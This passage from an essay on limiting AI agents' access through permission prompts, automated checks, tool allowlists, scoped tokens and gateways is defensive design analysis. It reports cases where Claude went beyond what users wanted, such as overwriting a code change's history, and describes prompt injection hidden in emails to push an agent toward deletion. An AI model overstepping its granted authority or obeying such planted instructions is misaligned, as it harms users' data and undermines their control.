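People may be more careful with their own code than these testers were in a test environment. The AI Marketing Collective's *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. Across 409,000 decisions, they missed about one threat in three, a much better result than in Anthropic's study. The players probably knew they were looking for threats, which suggests that people can often recognize a dangerous command but stop looking for one during ordinary work. The players also refused a harmless command to delete a folder 45% of the time.

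Some users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic says it replaced most prompts with an automated check mainly because people approve prompts out of habit and because interruptions keep the agent from working for long stretches. The second reason is partly commercial, since a more independent agent is a more useful product. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, Auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because keener users switched first.

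Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of them may want a different approach, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional request about the whole task than to a prompt for every step. This supports asking users once, when an agent first needs a new kind of access.

The automated check makes mistakes too. In tests on work by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite the change's history.

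Claude Code needs this kind of judgment because a command line is a generic executor, and blocking it would make the agent almost useless. Customers have a better option when a connector has narrow tools. They can block `delete_event`, and the agent can't use it even if nobody is watching.

### Filters between the agent and the connector

Some researchers have built filters that don't depend on the host's settings. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes one for Enclawed, agent software made by Metere's company. Metere wanted an agent to use Google's MCP server for Gmail without getting every tool that Google might offer. The filter works in three steps:

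1. Before the first call, it looks for a signed statement of who runs the server and how sensitive the data it handles may be. It checks the signature against a list of signers the customer trusts.
2. It compares each tool the agent tries to use with a list of permitted tools for that server. The Gmail list includes searching messages and creating drafts.
3. It refuses any other tool before the request leaves the customer's system, and records the decision.

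Google doesn't publish such a statement, so Enclawed supplies its own signed configuration for Google's server. Any tool Google adds stays off until someone adds it to the list. Only one edition of Enclawed fully enforces this, because the open edition usually warns instead of refusing.

In Metere's tests, a language model generated disguised tool names and forged statements, and the filter blocked them all. These attacks show that the filter enforces its list, but they can't measure how often a list would leave out a tool that someone needs. The filter also can't detect whether a permitted tool does something its description doesn't mention.

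Other systems differ mainly in when they set the limit. AgentBound gives each MCP server a permission manifest, much like a browser extension's. A manifest can stop a calendar server from reading unrelated files, but one that allows everything the server does leaves all the calendar tools available for every task. Progent checks tool calls against written policies, which a person or software has to prepare.

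MiniScope and AgenTRIM come closer to least privilege. As Parkinson and colleagues describe them, MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions and limits the agent to what its current task needs, while AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. Nobody has to write one list that covers every possible task, but the system has to determine what each task requires.

A filter can block legitimate work by removing a tool the task needs. Suppose it keeps each needed tool with probability r, independently of the others. A task that needs n tools then keeps them all with probability rⁿ. If r is 95%, a task that needs two tools has about a 90% chance of keeping both, but a task that needs ten has only about a 60% chance of keeping them all. A filter could let the agent request a missing tool, but a person or another program would then have to decide whether the task needed it.

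If a filter reads an email to decide which tools a task needs, an attacker may also try to hide an instruction in the email that makes deletion seem necessary. Anthropic's automated check avoids this by using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the content those tools return. A filter for connectors could use the same approach, but it would have less information about tasks that depend on what the agent finds, such as "do what Priya asks in this email".

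### A task that needs two tools out of 24

Suppose a file storage connector has 24 tools, of which 14 read, six create or edit, and four delete. Dropbox's connector had roughly this mix at the end of June 2026. If an employee asks the agent to find the latest budget and report the total, the agent needs only `search_files` and `read_file`.

| What the customer does | Tools that work | Unneeded tools | What a thief could do with the token |
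|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 24 | 22 | Read, change and delete all the employee's files |
| Blocks writing and deleting in the host | 14 | 12 | The same |
| Allows only the two tools | 2 | 0 | The same |
| Allows the two tools and uses a read-only token | 2 | 0 | Read all the employee's files |
| Allows the two tools and uses an account that can only read the budget folder | 2 | 0 | Read the budget folder |

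Allowing only two tools removes the other 22, including all ten that can change something. An attacker who hides an instruction in a file can no longer make the agent delete anything through this connector. But the agent could still open the payroll file, because `read_file` works on every file the employee can see.

The tool settings don't affect a thief, because Anthropic enforces them on its own servers, not at the storage service. A read-only token would help, but the customer can only get one if the service offers it and the connector accepts it.

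Giving the agent a separate account takes less cooperation from the vendor, since most storage services already let people share a single folder with another account. Claude Tag, Anthropic's version of Claude for Slack channels, works through its own accounts instead of an employee's, and Anthropic's setup guides for many services include creating a dedicated account. But someone has to create and perhaps pay for each account, and the agent won't find a file it needs, such as a budget, if a colleague saved it in another folder.

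A list of permitted tools also handles connector drift better than a list of blocked ones. A customer who had blocked the three writing tools in Dropbox's original connector would have had seven new ones to block six weeks later, while a customer who had allowed only two tools would not have had to change anything to keep access limited to those two.

### Who does the work?

Rentman, which makes software for equipment rental companies, has a connector with 55 tools. If it takes 30 seconds to understand each tool and choose a setting, one administrator needs about 28 minutes to set up the connector for everyone. If 1,000 individual customers each did the same, they would spend about 458 hours in total. Most would probably use a preset for all 55 tools or keep the defaults instead.

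Administrators also have a better reason than vendors to start with narrow access. In a course for administrators, Anthropic recommends giving most groups read-only connectors and adding write access once a team has shown a need for it. According to the course, adding access later causes employees no trouble, but removing it breaks the workflows they have built. An administrator can also widen access by changing one setting, and doesn't risk losing users as a vendor does.

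Vendors can make it easier for customers to narrow access by giving good advice. Netlify, which hosts websites, tells customers' administrators to always allow its read-only tools and require approval for those that write or delete, but each customer still has to make the change itself.

A large company can also run a gateway, a server that all its agents' calls pass through. A gateway can hide tools, check the details of each call and apply the same rules to several hosts. If the gateway also keeps the real tokens, an intruder who breaks into a host can't steal them there, though one who breaks into the gateway might get the tokens for every connector. Anthropic says Claude Tag can connect to a customer's own gateway with a short-lived token instead of a stored credential. But a company that runs a gateway needs staff to write the rules, investigate blocked calls and keep up with new tools,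 so few small businesses and almost no individuals are likely to run one.

Large buyers could demand narrower connectors, and everyone else might benefit. A vendor might well narrow a connector to keep a customer with 50,000 employees, even if it would ignore one person's complaint. Slack made a similar argument when it told developers that narrower permissions would help companies approve their apps.

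This may not help everyone. A company with a gateway can already reduce 24 tools to two, so the customers with the most influence have less reason to complain about the other 22. A vendor can also give a large customer its own version or settings and leave the public connector unchanged. Hosts already treat large customers differently. Claude still asks before acting by default on Enterprise plans, while individual plans are moving to Auto mode. ChatGPT's connectors are off by default for Enterprise customers but on for smaller businesses.

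Large buyers would probably help other customers more by demanding narrower scopes than by demanding fewer tools. Customers can hide tools themselves, but neither a host's settings nor a gateway can create a read-only scope that the API's owner doesn't offer. Once the owner builds that scope for one important customer, it has little reason to withhold the scope from the rest.
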